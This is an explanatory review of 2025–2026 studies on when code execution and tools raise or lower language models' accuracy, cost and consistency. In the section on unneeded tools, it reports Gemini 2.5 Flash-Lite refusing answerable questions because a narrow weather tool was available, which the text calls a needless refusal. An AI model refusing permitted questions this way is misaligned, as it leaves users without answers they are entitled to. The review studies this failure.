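Reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Zhang, Colas and colleagues (2025), in *Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks*, tested whether an ordinary model with Python could match them. They compared four pairs of models:

- DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1
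- Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite Thinking
- Qwen 3 30B Instruct and Qwen 3 30B Thinking
- Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B and QwQ 32B

The ordinary model in each pair could take up to ten steps, mixing text with Python code, which was then run. In the full system, CodeAdapt, the model also saw two of its own earlier solutions as examples. To choose these examples, the system had the model attempt five practice problems several times each, then kept the solutions that most helped the model solve the other practice problems.

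The table shows averages across the four pairs. The scores are percentages, except on the unrelated-words task, where they measure how different the words are.

| Task | Ordinary model, words only | With Python | With Python and examples | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow precise instructions (IFBench) | 35.2 | 41.1 | 50.3 | 42.1 |
| Write text under exact constraints (Collie) | 26.5 | 41.9 | 53.6 | 39.5 |
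| Track objects in a story (MuSR) | 56.2 | 48.9 | 62.8 | 53.7 |
| Choose unrelated words | 76.1 | 73.8 | 83.9 | 75.9 |
| Correct typing errors | 52.3 | 46.9 | 70.2 | 57.8 |
| Combine ten numbers to reach a target (Countdown) | 39.7 | 31.3 | 89.5 | 81.6 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 35.0 | 47.9 | 48.8 | 71.8 |
| Logic puzzles (Zebra) | 51.2 | 54.5 | 72.7 | 72.8 |
| Average | 46.6 | 48.3 | 66.5 | 61.9 |

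The full system beat the reasoning models on six of the eight tasks and in three of the four pairs, using 10% to 81% fewer output tokens. It lost in the Qwen 3 pair, and it was 23 points behind on competition mathematics.

Python alone raised the average by less than two points and lowered scores on four tasks. The largest fall was on Countdown, where Qwen 3 Instruct dropped from 94.7% to 37.9%. Zhang, Colas and colleagues suggest that a model may not know how to write a good program for a task even when one exists.

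For two of the models, they also tested the examples without Python. These averages cover all eight tasks:

| Model | Words only | Words and examples | Python | Python and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 44.7 | 50.1 | 50.6 | 70.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.6 | 53.5 | 50.5 | 68.0 |

Python and the examples each added 3 to 6 points alone, but together they added 20 to 25. The models apparently needed to see how to use Python on a task before it helped much.

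Some of these gains may have sources other than running code. The researchers found that Gemini rarely used code on the story task, yet its score there still rose. On the writing tasks, the code often checked drafts. In one example, the model drafted a paragraph whose sentences had to end with certain words, used Python to check them, found an error and corrected it.

On the tasks closest to structured ones, the full system shows no overall advantage over reasoning training. It averaged 70% across Countdown, competition mathematics and logic puzzles, while the reasoning models averaged 75%. The reasoning models had neither Python nor the examples, so this study can't show how much they would gain from running code.

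### Whether stronger reasoning narrows the gap

Tong and colleagues repeated their test with two 2026 models on 350 problems. GPT-5.4 scored 42.6% when reasoning in words, 41.4% when simulating code and 54.0% when running it. Running the code therefore added 12.6 points over simulating it, well below the 31.5-point gain in the main test. The gain shrinks to 8.6 points if the 26 missing results for Python count as failures.

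The results for Claude Opus 4.6 are harder to compare because the three routes have scores for different numbers of problems. It scored 52.7% on 330 problems, 73.4% on 158 and 77.5% on 138. If every missing result were a failure, reasoning in words would come first, with 174 correct answers against 116 and 107 for the other two routes.

*MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on puzzles with many interlocking constraints, such as placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. Models had to give a valid solution or state correctly that none exists. In one condition, they could use Python for up to eight rounds, including general-purpose solvers for such puzzles.

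| Model | Easier set, no tools | Easier set, Python | Harder set, no tools | Harder set, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.6% | 91.7% | 66.9% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3% | 90.2% | 42.6% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.2% | 89.8% | 18.5% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 82.7% | 71.8% | 39.5% | 41.3% |

GPT-5.5, the strongest model without tools, gained only 4 points from execution on the easier set but 14 on the harder one. Sonnet 4.6, which ran without extended reasoning, gained 52 points on the harder set. Better reasoning therefore seems to reduce the need for execution on problems of a given size, but larger problems increase it. Part of the gain probably comes from the solvers, which contain advanced search methods that the model didn't have to write.

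DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 11 points lower on the easier set when it had Python. Calling tools can itself reduce accuracy, and the limit on rounds may also have lowered some models' scores. Pati and colleagues did not tell the models about the limit, and cutting off the recorded runs after four rounds lowered accuracy by up to 37 points.

Training could also make models better at simulating programs. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) describes training models on written explanations of real program runs, then using reinforcement learning to improve their predictions of what code will output. The aim is to let a model check and correct its own code when running it is impractical, for instance because the code is incomplete or depends on other software.

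### A working program with execution switched off

Without tools, even strong reasoning models fail at long enough calculations. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) gave models part of a hidden formula and asked for its next term. The formula takes a row of zeros and ones and outputs a single zero or one. Each row switches on some of the formula's terms, and each of those terms equals 1 if three particular digits in the row are all 1. The formula outputs 1 if an odd number of those terms equal 1.

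The model received the known terms and 32 example rows with their outputs. It had to work out and remove the known terms' effect on each output, then find the three digits that explained what was left. With 127 known terms, it had to make up to 4,064 small checks before it could start searching for the new term. A random guess had a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

| Known terms | Sol 5.6, no tools | Sol 5.6, code | Opus 4.8, no tools | Opus 4.8, code |
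|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Both models used high reasoning effort. A larger formula requires more exact work but the same method, so the collapse is expected from the compounding argument. Four results for Sol 5.6 are missing because of server errors.

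Koplow and colleagues then tested whether having a working program was enough. Two small Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, first used code to find the next term of a formula with 31 known terms. The researchers kept the whole conversation, including the successful program and its output, and gave each model new examples for the following term. They told it it could no longer run code and allowed it one answer and three revisions. Neither model exceeded 0.4% accuracy on any attempt, which is no better than guessing.

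This is stronger evidence than a comparison of prompts, because the model already had a working program and lost only the ability to run it. The researchers did not repeat the test with Sol 5.6 or Opus 4.8. Sol 5.6 solved all ten of the 15-term problems without tools, so it might be able to work through a short program like this itself.

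## Experiments on what offering or calling a tool costs

Access to a tool can also make models less accurate, as happened in several 2026 studies with calculators, Python interpreters and lookup tools. Part of this loss is tool-use overhead, the accuracy a model loses because of the format and protocol of calling tools, regardless of what the tool returns. Most of these studies used questions the models could already answer, or tasks that left little for a program to do.

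### From plain reasoning to a working calculator

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, added tool use to a model one piece at a time. They tested three 2025 models on 500 school-level word problems from GSM8K, each in its original wording and in four versions with extra sentences. The main conditions form a chain:

1. The model reasons in words and has no tool.
2. The model follows the prompt format of an agent that calls tools, but still has no tool.
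3. The model can call a calculator, but the calculator returns nothing useful.
4. The calculator works.

The total change in accuracy is then the sum of three differences:

accuracy(4) − accuracy(1) = format + protocol + computation

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reasoning in words | 85.4% | 91.4% | 90.7% |
| 2. Tool-style format, no tool | 84.8% | 78.6% | 86.8% |
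| 3. Calculator that returns nothing useful | 30.6% | 50.9% | 48.8% |
| 4. Working calculator | 52.1% | 75.8% | 76.6% |
| Format (2 minus 1) | −0.6 | −12.8 | −4.0 |
| Protocol (3 minus 2) | −54.2 | −27.6 | −37.9 |
| Computation (4 minus 3) | +21.4 | +24.8 | +27.8 |
| Net change (4 minus 1) | −33.4 | −15.6 | −14.1 |

The format lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 0.6 points, and the protocol lowered it by another 54.2. The working calculator raised it by 21.4, leaving a net loss of 33.4 points.

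The formula always holds, because the middle conditions cancel out. The size of the protocol term is harder to interpret, because a calculator that returns nothing useful does more harm than the act of calling one, since the model may build its answer on an empty result. That harm disappears when the calculator works, so the method counts it as a loss in the protocol term and again as a gain in the computation term. The sum of the two terms, −32.8 points for Qwen3-4B, is a safer measure of how the working calculator affected a model that already used the format.

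The extra sentences, such as one describing a different person selling the same goods, tested whether irrelevant text makes tool use worse. They don't explain the losses, because the working calculator lowered all three models' scores more on the problems in their original wording than in the full test. The drops on the original wording were 39.8 points for Qwen3-4B, 16.4 for Qwen3-32B and 17.8 for GPT-4.1-mini.

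### Why the calculator did so badly

GSM8K problems usually take several steps, but Qwen3-4B called the calculator only 1.4 times per problem and Qwen3-32B about once. One problem asks how many clips Natalia sold in total if she sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. An agent that computes 48 ÷ 2 and answers "24" has used the calculator correctly but stopped before adding April's 48. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues attribute 58% of Qwen3-4B's errors and 70% of Qwen3-32B's to too few tool steps.

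They then trained a small classifier to decide, whenever the model tried to answer, whether it should make another call first. On a separate set of problems, this raised Qwen3-4B from 50.6% to 69.1%, and a prompt to reflect between calls raised it to 74.9%. Reasoning in words still scored higher, at about 83%. The two larger models gained much less. The classifier required another call whenever it estimated at least a 5% chance that one was needed, so it may have required one almost every time.

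Models also made errors that stopping early doesn't explain. In another condition, the calculator returned the correct final answer, but GPT-4.1-mini still got 18% of the problems wrong. Guo and colleagues saw the same kind of failure when they gave models an error-free puzzle solver.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues also argue that the calculator mostly duplicated what the models could already do. Qwen3-4B got 673 items right with the working calculator but wrong with the useless one, and it solved 90% of those in words. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the model solved 85% of all the items in words and so would have solved a high share of almost any selection.

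The losses were much smaller on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage. The agents had tools to search and read sentences, compare values and calculate. Accuracy fell by 2.5 points for Qwen3-4B, 1.1 for Qwen3-32B and 0.6 for GPT-4.1-mini. The researchers suggest that a model can recover from one poor search, whereas one wrong step spoils a chain of arithmetic. The models also had the passages in their prompts, so the tools could do little to raise or lower accuracy. The experiment did not test collections too large to fit in the prompt.

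The calculator is a poor stand-in for code execution on hard tasks because it evaluates one expression per call, while a program can carry out every step of a problem in a single run. Gao and colleagues found that writing and running whole programs raised a 2022 model's accuracy on GSM8K. The newer models in this test also had little room to improve, since a perfect tool could have added at most 15 points for Qwen3-4B and 9 for the other two.

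### Python on easy and hard questions

Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, gave models a full Python interpreter and let them decide when to use it. Each model first attempted every GSM8K question eight times without tools. A question counted as easy for a model if at least half of its attempts were right, and as hard otherwise. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the six models accessed through commercial interfaces. The last two columns combine the easy and hard questions, weighted by the number of questions in each group.

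| Model | Easy, no tool | Easy, Python | Hard, no tool | Hard, Python | All, no tool | All, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.3 | 95.0 | 11.2 | 17.0 | 95.3 | 91.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.0 | 86.5 | 11.9 | 62.9 | 85.2 | 83.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.0 | 72.8 | 23.4 | 68.5 | 36.4 | 69.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99.3 | 94.2 | 9.0 | 20.1 | 96.3 | 91.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 79.7 | 16.9 | 52.8 | 85.5 | 76.0 |
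| GLM-4.6 | 95.2 | 90.2 | 26.1 | 54.5 | 89.2 | 87.2 |

Python appears to lower accuracy on easy questions and raise it on hard ones, but some of this pattern would appear even if the tool did nothing, because the same eight attempts are used to sort the questions by difficulty and to set the baseline. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of several questions correctly. The questions it happens to do well on in the eight attempts count as easy, with an average baseline of 61%, and those it does badly on count as hard, with an average baseline of 31%. New attempts with a useless tool would average 50% on both groups, so the tool would seem to lower accuracy by 11 points on the easy questions and raise it by 19 on the hard ones.

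Combining the two groups removes this bias. Five of the six models still did worse with Python, by 2 to 10 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 33 points, but only because it scored 36% without tools, far below much smaller models in the same test. That low score looks like a fault in the prompt or the marking. The paper also gives Qwen2.5-7B's score with Python as about 88% in one table and 61% in another. These problems make the size of the effects less trustworthy than their direction.

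A second analysis sorted questions by success rate over 1,024 attempts without tools, enough to limit the effect of chance. Python raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy most on questions it got right 20% to 40% of the time on its own, and lowered it on those it got right more than about 80% of the time. Qwen3-8B still made an average of 2.2 tool calls on questions it almost always got right unaided. The commercial models also called Python about as often on easy questions (0.53 times) as on hard ones (0.58).

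Part of the cause may lie in training. Zeng and colleagues state the condition for a worthwhile call as

P(right with tool) − P(right without) > (λ / R) × extra cost

where R is the reward for a right answer and λ is the weight on cost. Reinforcement learning often rewards only the final answer, which sets λ to zero, so any gain in accuracy justifies a call, however small. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B this way, its calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem on competition mathematics. Further training with a small penalty for each call cut the average across three benchmarks from 5.1 calls to 1.7, and accuracy fell by about one point.

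The lack of a penalty for tool calls can explain wasted calls but not lost accuracy, since even a model with no reason to limit its calls should avoid a tool that makes it less accurate. The researchers attribute the lost accuracy to misjudgement. They trained another model, ReTool-32B, to prefer its correct solutions that used few calls over those that used many. On GSM8K, its calls fell from 2.5 to 0.5 per question and its accuracy rose from 87.3% to 94.2%. The training used similar problems, so some of the accuracy gain may come from practice.

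### Answers lost to an unneeded tool

A tool can do harm even when the model never calls it. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 pairs of questions for *When Tools Get in the Way*, covering ten subjects, each with its own narrow tool. One question in each pair needed the tool, such as "What is the current weather in Paris?" The other was on the same subject but outside the tool's function, such as which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather. Six models answered the second question in each pair with and without the tool available.

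| Model | Correct, no tool | Correct, unneeded tool available | Called the unneeded tool | Correct, with extra instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 95.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 97.6% |
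| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 83.6% |
| Average | 98.2% | 63.5% | 24.6% | 88.0% |

Flash-Lite lost 76 points while calling the tool in fewer than 8% of trials. In one case, it correctly named the anemometer without a tool, but with a weather tool it replied that it could only provide weather information, apparently treating the tool's purpose as a limit on what it could answer. Llama 3.3 instead called the tool on three-quarters of the questions that didn't need it. GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast were almost unaffected, so the loss doesn't occur in all language models. Model size doesn't explain it either, since Gemini 2.5 Pro lost a third of its answers and the small GPT-OSS lost almost none.

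A reply like Flash-Lite's is a needless refusal, not a confident falsehood.

Paturi and colleagues added an instruction telling the models that tools are optional and that "their availability does not limit your general knowledge". This recovered about 70% of the average loss. However, it also reduced GPT-OSS's tool calls on questions that needed a tool from 94% to 72%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on those questions fell by nearly nine points. Average accuracy on them still rose from 80% to 88%, mainly because Llama improved from 35% to 87%.

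Using the tool earlier in the same conversation had no consistent effect. Models lost 1,056 answers when the tool became available. After a successful tool call, they recovered 410 of these but lost 232 others. Each model answered each question only once per condition, so chance may account for some of these changes. The results also depend on a Gemini model, which did all the marking.

The losses were largest when the tool closely resembled what the question required, as when a model had a tool for definite integrals but had to find an indefinite integral. A Python interpreter is not so obviously limited to one type of problem, so it may cause fewer refusals of this kind. Narrow tools pose a greater risk for structured tasks. For example, an agent with only a supplier database tool might decline to explain a standard payment term.

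### Editing documents with tools

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested longer tasks in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. A model edits a real document and then has to undo the edit in a fresh session. For example, it splits an accounting ledger into a file for each expense category, then merges the files back in date order. A perfect model would recover the original, so the score measures how close the result is to the original in meaning rather than wording. Ten such round trips make 20 edits.

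Four models did the work with and without tools. Without tools, they had all the documents in the prompt and wrote out the edited files. With tools, they could read, write and delete whole files and run Python.

| Model | After 2 edits, no tools | After 2 edits, tools | After 20 edits, no tools | After 20 edits, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 89.2 | 71.5 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 90.7 | 66.1 | 63.4 |
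| GPT-5.1 | 90.8 | 83.2 | 60.5 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 84.4 | 49.5 | 40.4 |

Tools lowered the score by an average of 4.8 points after two edits (one round trip) and 5.9 points after 20, so most of the gap appeared in the first round trip. After that, scores fell at a similar rate with or without tools, and GPT-5.4's fell slightly less with them.

A program can change three lines of a file and leave the rest untouched, but the models often didn't use their tools this way. GPT-4.1 made only 10% of its edits with code and 75% by writing out the whole file, which carries the same risk of corrupting text as working without tools. GPT-5.4 made 45% of its edits with code. With tools, it read twice as many input tokens as without them, but it cost about the same and took less than half the time.

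Laban and colleagues left out tasks that a short program could complete, such as sorting a spreadsheet, because they considered such tasks unrepresentative of what people delegate. Every task required some understanding of the text. This is reasonable for a test of delegated work, but it excludes the tasks on which execution should help most, so the results are evidence about mixed editing work rather than counting, filtering or sorting.

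The harness was also basic, with no command to search and replace text. Microsoft's later clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, says that the harness does not represent production systems built for particular kinds of work, and that such systems can reduce the damage by checking each result.

### When a tool repays its overhead

Some experiments with code execution found gains of 30 points or more, whereas the calculator cost Qwen3-4B 33 points and the unneeded tools cost six models an average of 35. Simple arithmetic can reconcile these results. Let a be a model's accuracy without a tool, b the share of its right answers that the tool turns wrong, and f the share of its wrong answers that the tool turns right. Then

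accuracy with tool = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

and the tool helps when

(1 − a)f > ab

The counts that Zhang, Xiong and colleagues report are enough to work out these rates. Answering in words, Qwen3-4B got 2,136 items right and 364 wrong. Using the calculator made about 951 of the right answers wrong (b = 45%) and corrected about 117 of the wrong ones (f = 32%). For GPT-4.1-mini, b was 18% and f was 24%. If the rates stayed the same on harder problems, the calculator would neither raise nor lower accuracy when Qwen3-4B was right 42% of the time on its own and GPT-4.1-mini 57% of the time. The rates would probably change, but the calculation shows how much the result depends on the models' starting accuracies of 85% and 91%.

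The hidden-formula problems that Koplow and colleagues set are at the other extreme. Without tools, Sol 5.6 solved only 3% of those with 127 known terms, so a tool could have lowered its score by three points at most. The three-route experiments also started from a low baseline, about 17%, and the researchers ran the finished programs themselves, so having to follow a tool-calling protocol could not have lowered the models' scores.

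For the same reason, a tool call on the ten-row supplier file can correct few errors and could introduce new ones, but with 10,000 rows even a clumsy tool would be worth having.

*ReVision* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, on 11,572 questions about images, with and without tools for searching, reading web pages and running Python. The tools raised its accuracy on all six benchmarks, but the model got some questions wrong that it had answered correctly without them.

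The effect of tools on token use also depends on the task. In *TIDE-Bench*, tools added the most tokens on HotpotQA, with a fairly small gain in accuracy. On some mathematics sets they saved tokens, because short programs replaced long written reasoning, but accuracy hardly improved. Koplow and colleagues found that code raised average token use by at most about 35%. That increase occurred in 4-billion-parameter models that needed several calls, while 30-billion-parameter models often used fewer tokens with code than without.

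A tool's benefit also depends on how well it works and how much of the task one call completes. *The Tool Illusion* (Lou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared web agents that click and type with agents that could also call ready-made tools. On simulated shopping, coding, discussion and map sites, interfaces built by human developers raised all five models' success rates by 12 to 20 points. Tools written by GPT-4o lowered GPT-5's success rate from 39.2% to 37.4% but raised the much weaker GPT-5-nano's from 11.0% to 13.1%. Many of GPT-4o's tools were designed to handle a whole task, including the decisions along the way, and agents never called a large share of them. Lou and colleagues recommend using tools for fixed, predictable operations and leaving interpretation and planning to the agent. A database query that filters and counts suppliers fits that advice well, provided the agent has understood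 which suppliers the manager means.

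## Repeated runs: how consistent agents are with code, and when they use it

Most of the experiments described so far report only average accuracy, which can stay steady while the results on individual tasks change. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, ran one agent five times, and its overall score had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100. Yet the agent passed only 15 of the 32 scenarios in all five runs. It failed one scenario every time and passed the other 16 in some runs but not others. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove this variation. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that develop web applications, 113 of 980 tasks changed between pass and fail when one model ran twice at that setting.

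In one 2026 benchmark, code execution raised agents' average accuracy and pass^3, the chance that three runs of a task all succeed, by about the same amount. The gap between the two, which reflects how inconsistent agents are across runs, therefore stayed about the same.

### The same tasks with and without code execution

Zheng and colleagues built E-Bench from simulated versions of three Tencent products: a video game, a music service and a meeting planner. Each of its 323 tasks requires the agent to change something. In one video-game task, the agent edits a user's friend list. It must find the friends who have played with the user in the last 30 days, won at least half of those games and have no special status yet, then star the closest of them. It must also delete every friend who meets three other conditions. The agent gets credit only if it leaves the database in exactly the right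 state.

Every model attempted each task three times using the product's own tools, which look up and change records. In a second setting, the model could also write Python programs that called the same tools. The programs had no direct access to the database, so both settings offered the same data. This avoids the main weakness of the solar-cell and company-filing experiments.

Kimi-K3 had the best pass^3 without code, at 58.8%, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the best with code, at 68.7%. The main results don't support a closer comparison, because the with-code percentages for nine of the 11 models are consistent with a total of 284 tasks, not 323. The paper's appendix gives scores for a matched set, the 265 tasks that a twelfth model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, completed in both settings without triggering its content filter. In the table below, the gap is average accuracy minus pass^3.

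| Model | Average, no code | Average, code | pass^3, no code | pass^3, code | Gap, no code | Gap, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 71.5% | 75.8% | 56.6% | 63.8% | 14.9 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.8% | 75.3% | 56.6% | 64.2% | 14.2 | 11.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.3% | 79.9% | 52.5% | 66.0% | 16.8 | 13.9 |
| Grok 4.5 | 64.7% | 66.7% | 51.7% | 53.6% | 13.0 | 13.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.6% | 69.9% | 46.0% | 53.2% | 15.6 | 16.7 |
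| GLM-5.2 | 52.7% | 59.4% | 32.1% | 39.2% | 20.6 | 20.2 |
| Hy3 | 49.6% | 62.4% | 26.4% | 38.9% | 23.2 | 23.5 |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 48.6% | 50.7% | 33.2% | 27.9% | 15.4 | 22.8 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 48.3% | 60.5% | 23.4% | 41.5% | 24.9 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.0% | 59.1% | 24.2% | 36.6% | 19.8 | 22.5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 40.6% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 21.1% | 19.8 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36.5% | 47.5% | 19.2% | 26.0% | 17.3 | 21.5 |
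| Mean | 54.9% | 62.7% | 36.9% | 44.3% | 18.0 | 18.4 |

Code raised average accuracy for all 12 models and pass^3 for all but Seed 2.1 Pro. The gap between the two measures narrowed by three to six points for four models, hardly changed for three and widened by one to seven points for five. The gain for users is still substantial. For example, the number of tasks Opus 4.8 got right in all three runs rose by 36 with code.

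The changes in accuracy explain much of this pattern. Three runs disagree most often when the chance of success is near one half. A strong model that improves from 70% to 80% moves away from that point, while a weak one that improves from 36% to 47% moves towards it. If every task had the same success rate a, and runs were independent, the share of tasks with mixed results would be

P(runs disagree) = 3a(1 − a)

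The actual share of tasks that agents solved in some but not all of three runs (pass@3 minus pass^3) averaged 36% without code and 35% with it. In both settings, that was about half of what the formula gives for the models' average accuracies. Code therefore made these agents more accurate, but on average no more consistent than their higher accuracy alone would make them. Qwen 3.7 Max became much more consistent and Seed 2.1 Pro much less so, but three runs per task are too few to draw firm conclusions about any one model.

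### Why the inconsistency remains

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* considers three possible causes of inconsistent results: randomness, ambiguous instructions and changes of plan. Using a program removes randomness from the calculation, but the model still interprets the request and plans its steps anew in each run, and either can vary.

In one failed attempt at the friend-list task, Tencent's model Hy3 made an error of this kind. The database has two fields for a starred friend, one for each direction of the friendship. Hy3 set the wrong field, later checked the record and set the right one, but never cleared the wrong one. It met seven of the eight conditions for success and failed the task. A program that wrote to the wrong field would fail in the same way.

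The gains by task type weakly support the same conclusion. Code added 10.6 points on tasks that required filtering by several conditions and 7.6 on those that required exact judgements about thresholds or availability. Most tasks belong to more than one type, which makes the types harder to compare.

The process for creating the tasks may also have favoured code. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them using SQL and Python, and a task stayed in the benchmark only if at least two of three checking models, using the same tools, reached the same result. Everyday requests may more often involve questions that a program can't settle, so the average gain of eight points could be smaller in ordinary use.

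Code execution also reduced the amount of work, unlike the calculators in the previous section. The average number of tool calls per task fell from 60 to 16, because one program can make many lookups. The cost per task fell by 14% to 75% for all 11 models in the main test.

### When agents choose to write code

In the second setting, models could write code but didn't have to. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote it in every run of every task. Opus 4.8 wrote it in all three runs on 99% of tasks, Grok 4.5 on 95% and Kimi-K3 on 94%. Seed 2.1 Pro, MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were more selective. Each always wrote code on one sizeable group of tasks, sometimes on another and never on a third.

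It would be misleading simply to compare the runs that used code with those that didn't, because models tend to write code on harder tasks. Suppose a model faces 50 long tasks and 50 short ones, with these invented results:

| Tasks | Does the model write code when it can? | Accuracy, code unavailable | Accuracy, code available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 long tasks | Yes | 40% | 60% |
| 50 short tasks | No | 90% | 90% |

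On long tasks, code raised accuracy by 20 points compared with runs without it. The last column alone makes code seem to lower accuracy by 30 points, from 90% to 60%.

Zheng and colleagues could make this second kind of comparison because they also ran every task three times without code. The tasks on which models always wrote code had needed the most tool calls in the runs without it, and accuracy on them rose sharply when code was available. On tasks where models sometimes wrote code, average accuracy rose from 52.5% to 57.7%. On tasks where they never did, accuracy and the number of calls were almost the same in both settings.

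The near-tie on tasks without code also suggests that offering these models a Python tool did little harm. The narrow tools that Paturi and colleagues tested did much more harm, even when models didn't call them.

Pairing the tasks removes the difference in difficulty, but it doesn't show what would happen if a model had to write code on tasks where it chose not to. The mixed group is the hardest to interpret because a model might turn to code only when a run is already going badly, and the published averages combine all three runs of each task, so they don't separate runs with code from runs without it. The evidence is therefore stronger on the effect of offering code than on the effect of writing it in a particular case.

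These results seem to conflict with those of Zeng and colleagues, who found that commercial models called Python about as often on easy school problems as on hard ones. The reason may be that some requests show their difficulty more clearly than others. A request that involves checking hundreds of songs is obviously long, while a short word problem gives few signs that the model will get it wrong.

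### An older study of choosing badly

Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Large Language Models Between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, studied how six models from 2023 and 2024 choose between code and text. They used 14 tasks that a program can solve and compared seven ways of prompting or equipping the models.

With OpenAI's Code Interpreter, a tool for running Python, GPT-4o correctly multiplied small numbers in text and very large ones with code. It made errors on numbers in between, because it kept answering in text when they were too long for that. The weaker GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 switched to code for shorter numbers and made no errors at any length.

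Telling a model to write code did not solve the problem. The table shows GPT-4o's success rates on four of the tasks. The AutoGen prompt, from a framework for building agents, lets the model decide when to write code. In the last column, the model answers once in words and once in code, then combines the two answers.

| Task | Words only | Told to use code | AutoGen prompt | Code Interpreter | Both, then combined |
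|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply numbers | 38% | 100% | 100% | 84% | 99% |
| Combine numbers to make 24 | 23% | 5% | 88% | 18% | 33% |
| Work out a date | 88% | 64% | 65% | 76% | 86% |
| Plan how robots lift boxes | 57% | 30% | 21% | 50% | 65% |

How often an agent runs code is a poor guide to whether it uses code well. On the second task, the model mostly used code with both the plain instruction to do so and the AutoGen prompt, but it scored 5% with the plain instruction and 88% with the AutoGen prompt. With the plain instruction, its programs tended to resemble reasoning in words, checking particular calculations instead of searching through all the combinations.

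Answering in words worked better than writing code for dates, where the researchers think code restricted the model's reasoning. The box-lifting programs had to check constraints, plan and simulate the result, and the models often got part of this wrong. One program ran in an endless loop, while the answer in words was at least partly right.

No method was best on every task, because each one fixed a different fault. Combining the code and text answers had the highest average across the models, at 79.5% of the best score on each task, compared with 77.2% for always writing code. However, the combined method needs at least three model responses per question, and it did worse than always writing code for o1-preview, the strongest model tested.

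The researchers also had each model rate its chances of success with words and with code, then use whichever it rated higher. This worked well for GPT-4o, which scored 86.9%, but o1-preview scored 75.2%, below the 81.9% it got with words alone. *CodeSteer* (2025), a successor to this study, has a separate model choose code or words and write guidance for the model that will answer.

The most capable models in E-Bench wrote code on nearly every task, so underuse of code may now be less of a problem, at least on tasks that are obviously long. But frequent use of code doesn't show that a model can write the right kind of program.

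### Different ways of running code

Other 2026 studies varied the form of an agent's tools. In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) had three models fix 65 software faults, with ten runs per fault for each set of tools. One set was only a command line. Another added simple tools for searching, viewing and editing files to the command line, and a third instead added a search tool that took requests in ordinary language. In a fourth, the agent could act only by writing Python. The table gives pass^5.

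| Model | Command line | With simple tools | With ordinary-language search | Python only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 4.6% | 10.6% | 5.1% | 1.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 29.0% | 30.4% | 25.8% | 26.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.6% | 31.3% | 31.4% | 28.3% |

The agents could run programs in every condition, since a command line can start Python. The experiment therefore tests only whether agents do better when all their actions have to be code, not whether code execution helps. Requiring code didn't make the agents more consistent, but they used up to 42% fewer steps and 56% fewer tokens with Python than with the command line, at a similar success rate.

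The simple tools helped Qwen3-Coder, the weakest model, most, probably by preventing careless mistakes. Its broken edits fell from 1.64 to 0.19 per run, and its malformed commands from 0.96 to 0.01. For the two stronger models, the gains were about one fault in 65. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison for Kimi K2.5 with 30 runs per fault and found almost the same gain, but they used the same 65 faults, so it's unclear whether the gain would hold on others.

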